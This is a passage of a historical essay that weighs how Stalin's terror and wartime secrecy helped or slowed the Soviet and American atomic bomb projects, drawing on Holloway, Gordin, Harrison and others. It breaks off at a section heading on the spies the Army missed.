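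Gordin comes closest to making this argument. He points out that Stalin could force the economy to serve the bomb, search for uranium across Central Asia and keep a large army mobilized, all without civilian unrest. He thinks state terror could speed up everything except the physics. The first premise is well supported, since the designers of RDS-1 finished about seven months before the plutonium was ready. But this also means industry was still the slowest part of the project, even with all of Beria's power behind it.

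Khariton is the best witness for the second premise. He told Higgins that Beria knew nothing about physics but quickly understood what the project needed and helped to get it. When Higgins asked whether Beria's reputation had terrified him, Khariton said he had found Beria "quite helpful, actually". The Nuclear Museum quotes Khariton as writing that Beria "personified evil" but was also a "first class manager" who could finish any job. By the 1990s Khariton had nothing to gain from praising a man the Soviet state had executed as a traitor. But he had held a favoured position under Beria, and a mine director might have given a different account.

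Khariton also praised Beria mostly for qualities that do not depend on terror and would help any manager, such as a quick grasp of problems and good access to the country's ruler. But Beria did have one tool that came from the police. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that each nuclear plant had an official known as "Beria's representative", who acted as a kind of deputy director and kept watch on the others. This official could report a problem to Beria even if the plant's director wanted to hide it.

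Some leading physicists refused roles in the Soviet bomb project. Abram Ioffe, who had founded the Leningrad institute where many of the leading physicists trained, declined to lead the project in 1942 because of his age. Sakharov turned down the atomic bomb project more than once. Kurchatov took the job of leading it, but reluctantly, because he doubted a bomb would be ready in time for the war and wanted to do something useful sooner. The claim that nobody dared to refuse is much closer to the truth for suppliers, who faced prosecution, and for workers, who could not legally quit and sometimes had to carry out dangerous repairs on a reactor.

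Stalin overrode civilian needs even during a famine, but how much terror this required is less clear. Construction for the atomic industry took roughly 0.6 per cent of national output a year. The American government spent about 0.4 per cent of its country's output on the bomb in 1944 without arresting anyone for failing to deliver. The Soviet economy was also growing fast, which Harrison (2010), in *The Soviet Union after 1945*, attributes to the scope for recovery from the war and earlier shocks. This general recovery may therefore explain some of the speed with which the atomic plants were built. Gordin counts the industrial equipment that Stalin took from Central and Eastern Europe, but that depended more on winning the war than on frightening Soviet citizens.

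The fourth premise is the hardest to test. Groves also got scarce goods ahead of other customers, because the American government gave his orders a top priority rating. But American suppliers had plenty to sell and good reason to expect payment. Soviet factories were short of nearly everything and tended to hoard what they had, so a priority rating without a threat behind it might have achieved less. Police power could therefore plausibly have saved the project some months between 1946 and 1948. We can't estimate how many without knowing how fast suppliers delivered to other high-priority customers without police backing.

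### The arrests at Kharkov

Soviet physics suffered its clearest prewar loss at the Ukrainian Physico-Technical Institute in Kharkov. Shifman (2015), in *Introduction to Collection "Physics in a Mad World" (an Abridged Version)*, calls it the country's leading centre for physics research until the purge. In 1932 its scientists became the first in the Soviet Union to split an atomic nucleus. Landau ran the theory department. The institute also hired German and Austrian physicists who were in danger under Hitler because they were Jews or communists, so the Soviet Union, like the United States, had begun to benefit from scientists the Nazis had driven out.

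The police ended this in 1937 and 1938, when 11 of the institute's staff became victims of the repression. Landau had to flee the city. In December 1937 the police arrested Fritz Houtermans, a German communist who led the institute's neutron-physics group. They tortured him and threatened his wife until he confessed to being a German spy, and in May 1940 they handed him over to the Gestapo. Another victim was Alexander Weissberg, a Viennese engineer who had persuaded the industry ministry to pay for a new low-temperature institute. The director, Alexander Leipunsky, spent eight weeks in prison in 1938, accused of spying for Poland. Shifman calls his release almost unheard of.

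Soviet physics lost foreign contacts as well as people. Leipunsky and Weissberg had helped edit a journal that printed Soviet work in German, English and Russian. It closed in 1938. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, recalls that personal contact with Soviet colleagues became almost impossible from 1937. He adds that news of foreign work reached Soviet nuclear physicists slowly, which frustrated them.

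The effect on the bomb is harder to establish. Kurchatov, Khariton and most of the other key figures came from Ioffe's institute in Leningrad, so the arrests at Kharkov did not remove the project's future leaders. Kharkov also kept producing relevant work. In 1940 three of its physicists, Friedrich Lange, Vladimir Shpinel and Victor Maslov, wrote "The Use of Uranium as an Explosive", a memorandum that proposed a bomb and a way of separating uranium-235. Shifman's claim that they invented the concept of the atomic bomb is too generous, because Peierls and Otto Frisch worked out the case for a uranium bomb in Britain in the same year. The Soviet government did not act on the proposal, but Washington also neglected a better-argued report the following year.

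The arrests probably did the most harm to the small laboratory effort between 1942 and 1945, when a few more experts in neutron physics would have made a visible difference. After 1945, the shortage of plutonium was a bigger obstacle than the shortage of physicists. But Houtermans's specialty was also useful for reactors, so his group might have helped with those too.

### What losing scientists does to research

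Nobody seems to have measured how the purges affected the output of Soviet physicists. The closest substitute is a study of Germany, *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016), which compared university science departments that lost people with those that lost buildings. The Nazi government dismissed scientists for being Jewish or politically unwelcome, not for doing poor work, and Allied bombing later damaged some departments much more than others. Waldinger could therefore compare departments that suffered heavy losses with similar ones that did not.

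Waldinger found that when a department lost 10 per cent of its scientists, its output fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, a unit based on how much departments normally differ, and was still lower decades later. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings cut output by only about 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. The loss of "star" professors did the most damage, according to a summary by Clarivate, a company that analyses research publications.

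If Soviet physics worked in the same way, the arrests at Kharkov did more lasting harm than the wrecked laboratories of 1945. This inference is uncertain because Waldinger measured published research, while RDS-1 mostly required people to reproduce known results and build factories. The purges also frightened the scientists who kept their jobs. Waldinger compared departments by how many scientists they lost, so his method would miss the effect of that fear if it was equally strong in every department.

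In *The Anatomy of the Great Terror*, Zakharov and Sonin studied Stalin's purge of the army by tracing the 1,863 officers who held a general's rank in 1936. Within two years the police had arrested almost two-thirds of them, and almost half of the 1,863 had been executed. This is direct evidence that Stalin was willing to destroy expertise he would soon need. Bomb scientists fared far better ten years later, so the army's losses suggest only what might have happened to them.

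### Distrust, copying and repeated work

Beria also threatened his intelligence officers. Cathcart quotes him telling one adviser, "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar." According to a former KGB officer quoted by Carnegie Quarterly, Beria suspected a trick to make the Soviet Union waste huge resources on work with no future. An officer who has been threatened like this has little reason to insist that a surprising report is true. This may partly explain why Moscow left the British report of 1941 unused for about a year, though the government could have done little with it during the German invasion anyway.

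A longer delay followed. Stalin, Beria and Molotov were well informed about the Manhattan Project before Hiroshima, and Soviet agents had reported a date for the first American test. Kurchatov wanted to go faster, but the leaders saw no urgency. Beria's suspicion was probably one reason. The others were the war and the leaders' failure to see how much the bomb would matter in diplomacy, neither of which had much to do with terror.

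Critics also blame fear for the decision to copy the American bomb when Soviet scientists had a better design of their own. Khariton told Higgins that if the first test had not worked, "you can imagine what pleasures would have awaited us". He and his colleagues assumed that a second, hidden team was ready to replace them. But he also said they copied the American design because it had worked and the government wanted a bomb quickly. Copying probably saved time, since the scientists did not test their own design until two years after the copy, and a sensible manager with no fear of prison might have made the same choice. However, the copy was heavier and less powerful than the Soviet design. Hargittai adds that the scientists found the work frustrating because they could not use their own ideas.

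The time spent rechecking the stolen plans is also weak evidence that fear slowed the bomb, because a competent team would check a stolen design even in a free country. The design was finished well before the plutonium, so the checking may not have delayed the test unless it kept people from urgent work elsewhere.

Beria's personal distrust did little to slow the project. When the first reactor started in December 1946, he asked how he could be sure it was running. At the plutonium plant, he suspected the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov of showing him a metal other than plutonium. Alexandrov told him to feel how warm it was, and Beria replied that somebody could have heated it. Alexandrov then invited him to stay all night and see that it did not cool, and Beria walked off. After the first bomb test, he drove over to a physicist who had watched the American tests of 1946 and asked whether this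 one had looked the same.

These stories come from the scientists, who were not neutral witnesses, but they do point to a limit on what threats can achieve. Beria could not judge the physics, so he judged the scientists by their results. This works well for a copied bomb, because the design is known to work and a failure probably means that somebody made a mistake. In new research, an idea can fail even if nobody made a mistake, so scientists who expect to be punished for failure have good reason to avoid risky ideas. The political scientist Jacques Hymans goes further and argues that rulers slow down their own nuclear projects when they interfere with their scientists' professional autonomy.

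### Kapitsa's protest

Kapitsa was the one senior scientist who told Stalin directly that the project was badly run. In November 1945 he complained that the Soviet Union was "merely trying everything the Americans did, instead of finding our own way". His letter comparing Beria to a conductor who couldn't read the score included a postscript asking Stalin to show it to Beria. He wrote that the letter was useful advice and not a denunciation, the kind of secret accusation Soviet citizens often sent to the authorities about one another.

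Soon afterwards Beria sent Kapitsa an inlaid double-barrelled shotgun. Higgins calls this an invitation to suicide, though it might also have been an ordinary, expensive present. Kapitsa also wrote to Molotov, arguing that seeing atomic energy only as a means of destruction was as absurd as seeing electricity mainly as a power supply for the electric chair. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Beria thought such ideas dangerous. Kapitsa lost his institute in August 1946.

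Kapitsa was probably wrong if he thought a Soviet route would be quicker. He had a better case on cost, since the Soviets went on to build a large electromagnetic enrichment plant of the American type and then closed it. His dismissal may have done more harm by discouraging others from objecting. Anyone who disagreed with Beria's methods had now seen a world-famous physicist lose his laboratory for saying so, and we cannot know how many people kept quiet as a result.

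Some bad news still reached Stalin. Beria wrote to him that the project could not meet Kurchatov's first dates. The first test came 20 months after its original deadline, and both Kurchatov and Khariton kept their posts. Scientists could apparently admit to technical delays safely, but not criticize Beria, as Kapitsa had done.

### Why the scientists worked

Soviet scientists rarely named fear as their main motive. In 1988 Sakharov wrote that he and his colleagues had thought their work "absolutely necessary" to achieve a balance in the world. Peierls agrees that they wanted to restore the balance with the United States, and adds that by no means all of them had any affection for Stalin's regime. They had just lived through a war in which their country nearly perished. Holloway, as Carnegie Quarterly reports, found that they also welcomed the chance to prove the worth of Soviet science. They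 felt that the real responsibility lay with the Americans, who had already built and used the bomb.

People who look back on a success may prefer to remember patriotism, so these statements need some support from what the scientists did. Sakharov kept working on nuclear weapons until 1968, fifteen years after Stalin's death, and helped design the most powerful bomb ever tested. He did not disown his early work in his memoirs, although by then the state had sent him into internal exile for criticizing it. Fear of Beria cannot explain any of this, but interest in the physics could, and the privileges presumably helped.

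A famous story holds that the state based its rewards for the first test on the punishments supposedly planned for failure. In Hargittai's version, the men Beria would have shot became Heroes of Socialist Labour, those who would have received the longest prison terms got the Order of Lenin, and so on down the list. Peierls states as fact that Stalin and Beria had a list of scientific leaders to arrest if the tests failed. Holloway said in 2018 that nobody had ever found such a list and that he did not believe the story, though he thought it showed how the scientists saw their position.

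Holloway's doubt seems right. The pattern of awards is no evidence that a list of punishments existed, because a government that rewards or punishes people according to their responsibility will put the same names at the top either way. The story does suggest that the scientists talked and joked about the danger, at least in later years.

Very few leading bomb scientists were arrested. Carnegie Quarterly says those working on the bomb came through relatively unscathed, and Kapitsa's house arrest is the best-known exception. Khariton looked like an obvious target. He was Jewish and had studied in Cambridge, his mother lived in Palestine, and the Soviet authorities had sent his father to the camps in 1940. According to one personnel report, he paid too much attention to professional qualifications and not enough to politics when hiring, but he stayed in charge. The project protected Jewish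 physicists from persecution, and Landau joked that this was the first time the atom bomb had proved to be a defensive weapon. Yakov Zeldovich, a leading theorist, found refuge at Arzamas-16 when he got into trouble in Moscow.

The lack of arrests shows that Beria was careful with people he needed, but it does not prove a lack of fear, because everybody in the project remembered 1937. *A new answer to the Needham Question* (2011) compares biology and physics under Stalin. Both sciences did well until the purges, and both lost some of their best people. Stalin then backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and biology was largely destroyed. Physicists got more freedom, especially inside the closed weapons centre, because the state needed nuclear weapons.

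Peierls offers a different explanation, crediting brave physicists such as Ioffe and Igor Tamm and the absence among physicists of an ambitious charlatan like Lysenko. This fits the 1930s, when physicists fought off an attack by Marxist philosophers long before anybody wanted a bomb. In the late 1940s the authorities themselves suppressed a second attack, which Peierls attributes partly to the importance of nuclear weapons. On either explanation, physics did well where political pressure on it was weaker, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear made physicists more productive.

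### Where the historians differ

Gordin, Holloway and Alexei Kojevnikov, a historian of Soviet physics, emphasize different parts of the story. Kojevnikov's book *Stalin's Great Science* begins with the paradox that world-class science developed in the Soviet Union despite political violence, isolation and restrictions on information, according to the University of Georgia's *Book explores science under Stalin*. *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism* (2012) cites him to support its view that repression caused no general decline and that Soviet science made remarkable advances while the state was suppressing some scientific theories.

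Repression may still have harmed Soviet physics. The state spent heavily on the subject after 1945, so it could grow and still achieve less than it would have done with Bronstein and Houtermans at work. Kojevnikov's argument is a good answer to the claim that terror must ruin science, but it does not establish whether terror sped up or slowed the bomb.

Kojevnikov and Gordin have also compared the Soviet Union with other countries. Beyler, Kojevnikov and Wang (2005) study how political pressure changed the membership of leading scientific bodies in the Soviet Union, Germany and the United States. Gordin, Grunden and colleagues (2003) find that people tried to impose an ideology on science in several countries, including the United States during the McCarthy era, often inconsistently. In an essay for The Point, Gordin suggests that Soviet science is best understood through its ideology and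 scale. So he does not explain all of Soviet science by terror, and his remark about the bomb is mainly about industry.

Holloway treats fear as part of the background to the scientists' work. He gives more weight to the strong physics community that Ioffe and others had built before the war, and calls it the closest thing to civil society in Stalin's state. He describes the decision to build a bomb in a devastated country as "an enormous exercise of political will". Gordin attributes much the same achievement to state terror. This is their most important difference, because a government can have the political will to put a project first without terrorizing anyone.

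### Separating priority from fear

Britain's slower project cannot settle the question, because it had both a lower priority and no secret police behind it. We need cases in which either priority or coercion changed while the other stayed roughly the same. The Soviet project provides three imperfect ones.

| Change | Fear | Priority | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beria takes over from Molotov, late 1944 | Probably higher | Still low | Work speeds up somewhat, but remains a laboratory project |
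| Stalin orders the crash programme, August 1945 | Beria still in charge | Much higher | Rapid growth, and a first reactor within 16 months |
| Stalin dies and Beria falls, 1953 | Lower | Still high | Some scientists leave, and a two-stage bomb works in 1955 |

Beria's takeover of the project in late 1944 is the best test of what he could do without priority. Holloway says the project moved faster under him, so he made some difference. But his requests to Stalin in May 1945 were still modest, and the great expansion came only after Hiroshima, when he was already in charge. This suggests that priority mattered more than Beria's reputation. However, Stalin's order also gave Beria new powers over the rest of the economy, so more people had reason to fear him and the project had a greater claim on resources.

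The project lost both Stalin and Beria in 1953, so its later progress helps show whether it depended on them. Terror had eased by the time Soviet physicists found the two-stage idea, and they still turned it into a working bomb about as quickly as the Americans had. But the project already had its factories and trained staff, so this is better evidence about running a weapons programme than about building one from nothing. Carnegie Quarterly also reports that some scientists quit after Stalin's death. If they had wanted to leave earlier, coercion had been keeping skilled people in the project, which is modest evidence that it helped.

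On this evidence, fear probably saved some time in supply and construction, but caused some delay through the loss of physicists in the 1930s and the distrust of good intelligence. Most of the delay came before August 1945 and most of the time saved came after it, so a historian who measures only the 48 months of the crash programme will overestimate how much fear helped overall.

The records of other Soviet weapons projects may offer better evidence. Stalin's government also invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines after the war. If projects with similar priority but no police chief in charge got steel and machinery just as quickly as the bomb project, Beria's threats added little. If they had to wait longer, Gordin's claim about state terror would be much stronger.

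## Weighing what secrecy cost each side's laboratories

Fear of arrest mainly affected Soviet scientists, but scientists in both countries worked under strict secrecy. Each government kept technical facts from some of the people who needed them. We can trace a few of these facts through each programme to see where they were held up and how the delay affected the work.

### Groves's rule and the Los Alamos exception

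In his memoirs, Groves called compartmentalization, the rule that people learn only what their own job requires, "the very heart of security". Scientists needed permission to discuss sensitive subjects with colleagues at another site. Groves also hoped the rule would keep them working on the bomb instead of exploring other people's work out of curiosity.

Oppenheimer won an exception for Los Alamos, where physicists, chemists and explosives experts had to solve design problems together. He held a weekly colloquium at which the scientific staff heard about progress across the laboratory. Groves disliked it but let it continue. In exchange, the staff accepted tight controls on contact with the outside world, including a remote site, censored mail and limits on travel.

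Richard Feynman, who had worked at Los Alamos as a young theorist, described what could happen at a site without such meetings in his 1975 talk *Los Alamos from Below*. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers moving tanks of uranium solution with no special care. The officers in charge knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and knew the plant would never hold that much at once. But nobody had told them that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons cause fission so readily that far less uranium can start a chain reaction in solution. The solution would not explode like a bomb, but the radiation could kill people nearby.

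Oppenheimer sent Feynman to Oak Ridge. If the officers there objected to telling the staff about the danger, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew. The officers agreed within minutes, and the engineers then redesigned parts of the plant. The story may have been embellished over thirty years of retelling, but it shows how a secrecy rule meant to protect the bomb could endanger the people making its material.

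Compartmentalization may also have delayed a better way of enriching uranium. Philip Abelson, a Navy physicist, had developed thermal diffusion, which separates the two forms of uranium by heating one side of a column of liquid and cooling the other. The method could not make bomb-grade uranium, but it was good at the first stage of enrichment. Ord says the Americans realized only very late in the war that they could run several methods in series, which made enrichment much more efficient. Oppenheimer suggested using the Navy's method this way in 1944, after learning how far Abelson had got. But Groves had known about the Navy's work since 1942, so the delay was partly due to his own failure to see its use.

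### Szilard's eighteen months

Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that compartmentalization had delayed the project by about 18 months. By his account, the people who knew the two halves of the argument could not discuss them, so the Americans were slow to see that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. His figure is close to the 19 months between March 1940, when Frisch and Peierls, in Britain, made the case for a uranium bomb, and Roosevelt's decision of October 1941.

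Ord's account supports part of this. American scientists thought mainly about slow neutrons, which uranium absorbs more easily. But in a slow-neutron bomb, heat would drive the uranium apart before much of it had reacted. The solution was to use fast neutrons, which the Americans overlooked for two years until the British told them.

Secrecy is not the only possible explanation for the delay. Ord notes that the German programme also seems to have missed the idea of a fast-neutron bomb, while Soviet physicists worked it out. The American effort was small and badly run at the time, so knowing sooner might not have saved the full eighteen months. The delay also came before Groves took command, so it is evidence against the earlier secrecy, not his rule.

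Szilard himself had been the first to press for secrecy. In early 1939 he tried to stop Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris from publishing on the chain reaction. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway, in March and April, and on 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave atomic secrecy a permanent legal basis, as the historian Alex Wellerstein describes in *Restricted Data* (2021). The book is named after a category the act created, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. A document normally becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody produces it, even outside the government, until officials decide that it is safe to publish. Lawyers later called such information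 "born secret".

Early drafts of the law had put more weight on sharing scientific information. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which broke in February 1946, helped persuade Congress to tighten them. The maximum penalty for passing on Restricted Data with intent to harm the United States was death. The act also cut off Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, so British engineers had to repeat work the Americans had already done.

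Anyone could read the American law on nuclear secrecy. When the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the editors fought the case in court until the government dropped it.

### How stolen facts reached Soviet physicists

Very few people in the Soviet project were allowed to know which facts came from spies, and for much of the war Kurchatov was almost the only physicist who read the intelligence reports. Because he had to pass their contents on as his own suggestions, his colleagues could not tell whether a figure was an American measurement or his guess. They might waste weeks checking a measurement or trust a guess too easily, though they were also less likely to accept a false report just because it came from America.

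According to Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, Soviet scientists wrote reports by hand because the authorities did not trust typists. In typed documents, the author filled in the key words by hand. Laboratory notes called neutrons "zero points", and the government's 1946 order for the first bombs described them as jet engines. Code names cause little trouble once everyone has learned them, but handwritten reports are slow to copy, so fewer colleagues can check them.

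Some Soviet scientists suspected that a hidden team was working on the same problems, but they could not have compared results with it. At Los Alamos, a scientist could find out at the next colloquium who else was working on a problem.

The rules slowed the exchange of published science too. In *Secret Leviathan*, Harrison describes how Vladimir Fridkin, an engineer at Moscow's Institute of Crystallography, built a photocopier in the early 1950s. Colleagues began asking him to copy articles from foreign journals. When the KGB heard about this, it ordered the machine destroyed.

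### Harrison's secrecy tax

Mark Harrison, a British economic historian, has tried to measure how much such rules harmed the Soviet state. He uses "state capacity" to mean, roughly, a government's ability to make decisions and have loyal, competent people carry them out. He argues that some secrecy increases this capacity because a ruler who decides in private escapes lobbying and criticism, but that beyond a certain point more secrecy reduces it because officials cannot get the information they need. He calls this the secrecy/capacity tradeoff.

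An earlier paper, Harrison (2012), in *Secrecy, Fear, and Transaction Costs*, sets out a similar tradeoff as an equation:

r = x − s − t

Here x is everything the economy could produce, s is what people divert through unauthorized deals, t is the cost of doing authorized business, and r is what remains for the ruler. More secrecy lowers s, because unauthorized deals become harder to make, but it raises t. The ruler does best where a little more secrecy would add as much to t as it takes off s.

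For example, if x is 100 and moderate secrecy makes s 15 and t 10, the ruler keeps 75. If stricter rules cut s to 10 but raise t to 30, he keeps only 60. Harrison admits that his evidence shows only that t rose with secrecy. He has no measure of s, so he cannot prove that Stalin's secrecy exceeded the best level.

The "secrecy tax" is the part of their time that officials spend looking after secret papers. *Accounting for Secrets* (Harrison, 2013) compares it to a tax on turnover, because officials had to do paperwork each time a secret document changed hands. They tracked every document until somebody burned or archived it. The ledgers were secret too, so officials had to track those as well.

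The KGB's archives in Russia are closed, so Harrison used those of its branch in Soviet Lithuania. The branch had about 1,200 employees, who handled 1.3 million secret items in 1973, or about 1,000 each. Harrison sorted 3,433 management files by the keywords in their catalogue descriptions. Of the files opened between 1954 and 1982, 34 per cent dealt with keeping track of secret papers.

He estimates that the American departments of defense, state and justice spent $5.7 billion protecting classified information in 2010. That was 3.1 per cent of the $184.6 billion he counts as the direct cost of their work, so the Lithuanian share is about eleven times as high.

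This comparison is rough, because one figure is a share of files and the other a share of money. The American total also includes the pay of soldiers who do little paperwork. If only a quarter of the $184.6 billion paid for office work, the American share would be about 12 per cent, roughly a third of the Lithuanian figure. The Soviet burden still looks heavier, but perhaps not ten times heavier.

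The Lithuanian figure of 34 per cent also depends on which papers survived. It rises to about 70 per cent for files opened after 1982, mainly because hundreds of ledgers from 1984 and 1985 were not burned as usual. Harrison thinks 34 per cent is, if anything, too low, because earlier ledgers were lost.

Harrison's main figure covers the years after Stalin, but his data also include the years of the bomb project. Of the files opened between 1940 and 1953, only 8 per cent dealt with tracking secret papers, while 76 per cent dealt with fighting Lithuanian rebels. Tracking accounts for about a third of the remaining files, as it does in the later period. But a secret police office may not be typical, and Harrison doesn't claim that every Soviet agency spent a third of its effort this way. Laboratories also had experiments to run, so their share was probably lower.

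### The secrecy law of 1947

Harrison's other main evidence comes from a sudden change in the law. Two Soviet biologists, Nina Klyueva and Grigorii Roskin, had shared early results on a cancer treatment with American specialists, which Stalin treated as a betrayal. A decree of 9 June 1947 set harsh penalties for revealing state secrets or losing secret papers, even by accident. In the second half of that year, party branches and ministries held hundreds of closed meetings to condemn the two biologists. The state prosecutor publicized cases of people sentenced to four or more years of forced labour for carelessly losing documents.

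In March 1948 the Soviet government issued 47 pages of instructions on handling secrets. Siddiqi (2023), in *The materiality of secrets*, finds that most of their 33 sections dealt with how documents were moved and who had access to them. Every workplace had to have a secret department in contact with the security ministry. The instructions were top secret, so officials cleared only for "secret" papers could not read the rules they had to obey.

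Harrison traces the effects in the records of the Gulag, the Soviet system of labour camps. The location of a camp was now a state secret, but a camp could not order goods without giving an address. In Moldavia, the local oil distributor returned the camps' fuel orders because it could accept secret orders only from military units. The state bank refused payments from camps that identified themselves by mailbox number, and charged a 100-rouble penalty for each incorrect one.

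Officials responded by writing to their superiors, which made the superiors share the blame if anything went wrong. One proposal was to rename the camps as military units. The interior ministry's accountants pointed out that military units could not have overdrafts, and the camps owed the bank 10.6 billion roubles. The file begins in February 1949, but the ministry issued no new rules until February 1953. Until then, camps mostly kept working by bending the rules, and the fear gradually faded.

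Secrecy probably hindered the bomb project less than this case suggests. The camps that built the atomic plants belonged to a separate branch of the interior ministry, and according to the same file, that branch already had a system for shipping goods by rail under mailbox numbers. The project could also take disputes straight to Beria, whereas an ordinary camp commandant had to wait for several departments to agree.

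### Fomin's and Åslund's objections

Harrison thinks the Soviet Union was so secretive mainly to keep the ruling party in power. Dmitry Fomin, an economist at a state research institute in Novosibirsk, disagrees. In *The myth of Leviathan*, Fomin (2024) argues that the main cause was military danger, and that secrecy was common to the countries that fought the Second World War and then the Cold War. He says the Soviet Union stood out because it stayed mobilized for war longer.

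In *The history of secrecy in the context of wars*, Fomin (2026) dates the most open Soviet period from the end of the civil war to the mid-1930s, and the most secretive from the late 1930s to the end of the 1950s. He argues that Russia has made mistakes in its information policy during the war in Ukraine because it neglected Soviet experience.

Fomin's dates broadly fit the danger of war. His argument is strongest for the bomb, which any government would have kept secret, and weaker for Soviet secrecy in general. Harrison shows that Soviet books had stopped mentioning the censor's office by 1931, during Fomin's open period. The government published only 3,990 of the 32,415 decrees it issued between 1930 and 1941. In August 1948 the interior ministry refused to tell the finance ministry how many prisoners and guards the budget had to pay for. Fear of foreign armies explains that refusal poorly,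 since both ministries belonged to the same government.

Fomin may be right about the motive, but a lost payment or an unread safety warning does the same damage whether the rule that caused it was meant to protect the country or the party.

In a 2023 review of *Secret Leviathan*, the economist Anders Åslund objects to Harrison's claim that a little secrecy is useful. He points out that the Nordic countries have had very open governments since the eighteenth century and have the least corruption and the greatest state capacity in the world. His objection is fair for ordinary government business but applies less to weapons, because even Sweden kept its nuclear weapons research secret in the 1950s and 1960s.

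### What each side managed to hide

American secrecy failed against the Soviet Union. Fuchs and Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, gave Moscow information on the implosion bomb. Oppenheimer's colloquium probably did not cause the worst of these leaks, because Fuchs worked on implosion himself and would have known the design even under Groves's stricter rule. Compartmentalization limited what minor spies could pass on. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, knew mainly about the parts his workshop made and supplied only rough sketches.

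The same rules worked well against Germany and Japan, neither of which learned how close the Americans were to a bomb. But the secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

Soviet secrecy hid the preparations for the 1949 test, and the Americans learned of the test only afterwards, from radioactive debris in the air. This may have given the Soviets some time, since Truman announced his decision on the hydrogen bomb only five months after the test.

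The elaborate tracking of documents probably contributed less to this success than closed borders, closed cities and the lack of American agents in the country. A ledger can show who lost a document, but it does not stop a trusted scientist from telling a foreign spy what the document says. Soviet intelligence learned American secrets mostly from people who were allowed to know them, and American intelligence had no such sources in the Soviet project.

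Secrecy can also leave leaders uninformed. Truman became vice president in January 1945, but Roosevelt did not tell him the details of the bomb. Officials briefed Truman within two weeks of his becoming president in April, after Roosevelt's death. By then Stalin had known about the American project for years. In the Soviet Union, the problem could last for decades. Harrison (2017) concludes in *Secrecy and State Capacity* that by the 1980s the state had hidden its military spending so well that not even Mikhail Gorbachev, the country's leader, could find out the true figure.

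### Signs that secrecy is hurting the work

Outsiders can rarely observe the harm from secrecy directly, because the documents that record it are usually secret too. The table below lists signs of such harm, with another possible explanation for each.

| Sign | Example | Another explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Workers are unaware of a danger that colleagues elsewhere understand | Uranium solutions at Oak Ridge | The hazard was new to everyone |
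| A team keeps making an error that another team has corrected | American work on slow-neutron bombs until 1941 | The team knew of the correction but rejected it |
| Teams repeat work because they cannot see each other's results | British work after the 1946 act | Managers wanted competing attempts |
| Staff cannot read the rules they must follow | The Soviet instructions of 1948 | Supervisors explained the rules to them |
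| Managers use secrecy to avoid inspection | Soviet arms designers of the 1930s, who hid projects from buyers and rivals | The inspectors really were a security risk |

Duplicated work is the least reliable sign that secrecy did harm, because both bomb programmes sometimes duplicated work on purpose. Such duplication is useful if somebody can compare the results, so an observer should check whether anyone was allowed to see both sets.

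A hazard that some people in the programme already understand is stronger evidence of harm from secrecy, because withholding the warning has no technical benefit. Accidents of the same type at several sites would suggest that reports of the first one did not reach the others. Having few reported accidents is not reassuring in a very secretive programme, since the sites may be hiding accidents from each other as well as from the public.

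Another useful measure is how long it takes to get an exception to the rules. At Oak Ridge, officers agreed within minutes to let the engineers learn about the danger, while the Gulag's officials spent four years deciding how a camp should write its address. The two cases differ in urgency, and Feynman had Oppenheimer's authority behind him. It would be fairer to compare routine requests, such as how many days a scientist waits for permission to ask another laboratory a technical question.

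## Surveillance and loyalty tests in the American programme

The American government controlled its scientists as well as their documents. During the war, the Army opened their letters and had some of them followed. Afterwards, officials could bar a physicist from secret work because of his friends or his politics. How coercive this was depends on what happened to the people the authorities distrusted.

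### Watching the wartime scientists

The Manhattan Project had its own counterintelligence corps, with eleven branch offices from New York to Pasadena. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, the corps placed undercover agents in laboratories and plants and gave them hidden recorders. Its surveillance squads posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers. Bodyguards accompanied Oppenheimer and Fermi almost everywhere, and one security officer proposed that Oppenheimer's guards also keep a check on him.

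At Los Alamos, censors opened private mail from December 1943 and security staff listened to some long-distance telephone calls. Until autumn 1944 residents could leave the area only in emergencies, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. When Feynman sent his wife puzzles in code, officials questioned him and asked him to stop, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*. Groves claimed in his memoirs that the scientists had asked for the censorship. McClenahan's *Mail Censorship … A (Mostly) Serious Business In Los Alamos* quotes one physicist who found it natural in wartime.

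The scientists had some bargaining power. Groves had planned to put them in uniform as officers, but he backed down when many of Oppenheimer's prospective recruits objected. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's assistant director, resigned after six weeks because of the security rules and the living conditions. He went on advising the project part-time from Berkeley.

Young physicists with communist friends were especially vulnerable. In early 1943 agents learned that people at Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory were passing information to Soviet officials through the American Communist Party. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted those it could and kept them under observation in harmless jobs. Rossi Lomanitz, a 21-year-old physicist there, lost his draft exemption that summer, and Oppenheimer's appeals for him failed. In these cases the Army used the draft to punish people without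 a trial, though it was also drafting millions of other young men.

Army counterintelligence also suspected Oppenheimer. In June 1943 one of its officers, Boris Pash, reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Groves ordered his clearance anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". In August Oppenheimer told Pash that a friend had acted as a go-between for Soviet officials, but he named the friend, Haakon Chevalier, only when Groves ordered him to. Chevalier, who taught French literature at Berkeley, lost his post, although the National Counterintelligence Center thinks it unlikely that he passed on any secrets. Groves protected Oppenheimer, and Beria spared Altshuler, because their projects needed them.

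### The spies the Army missed

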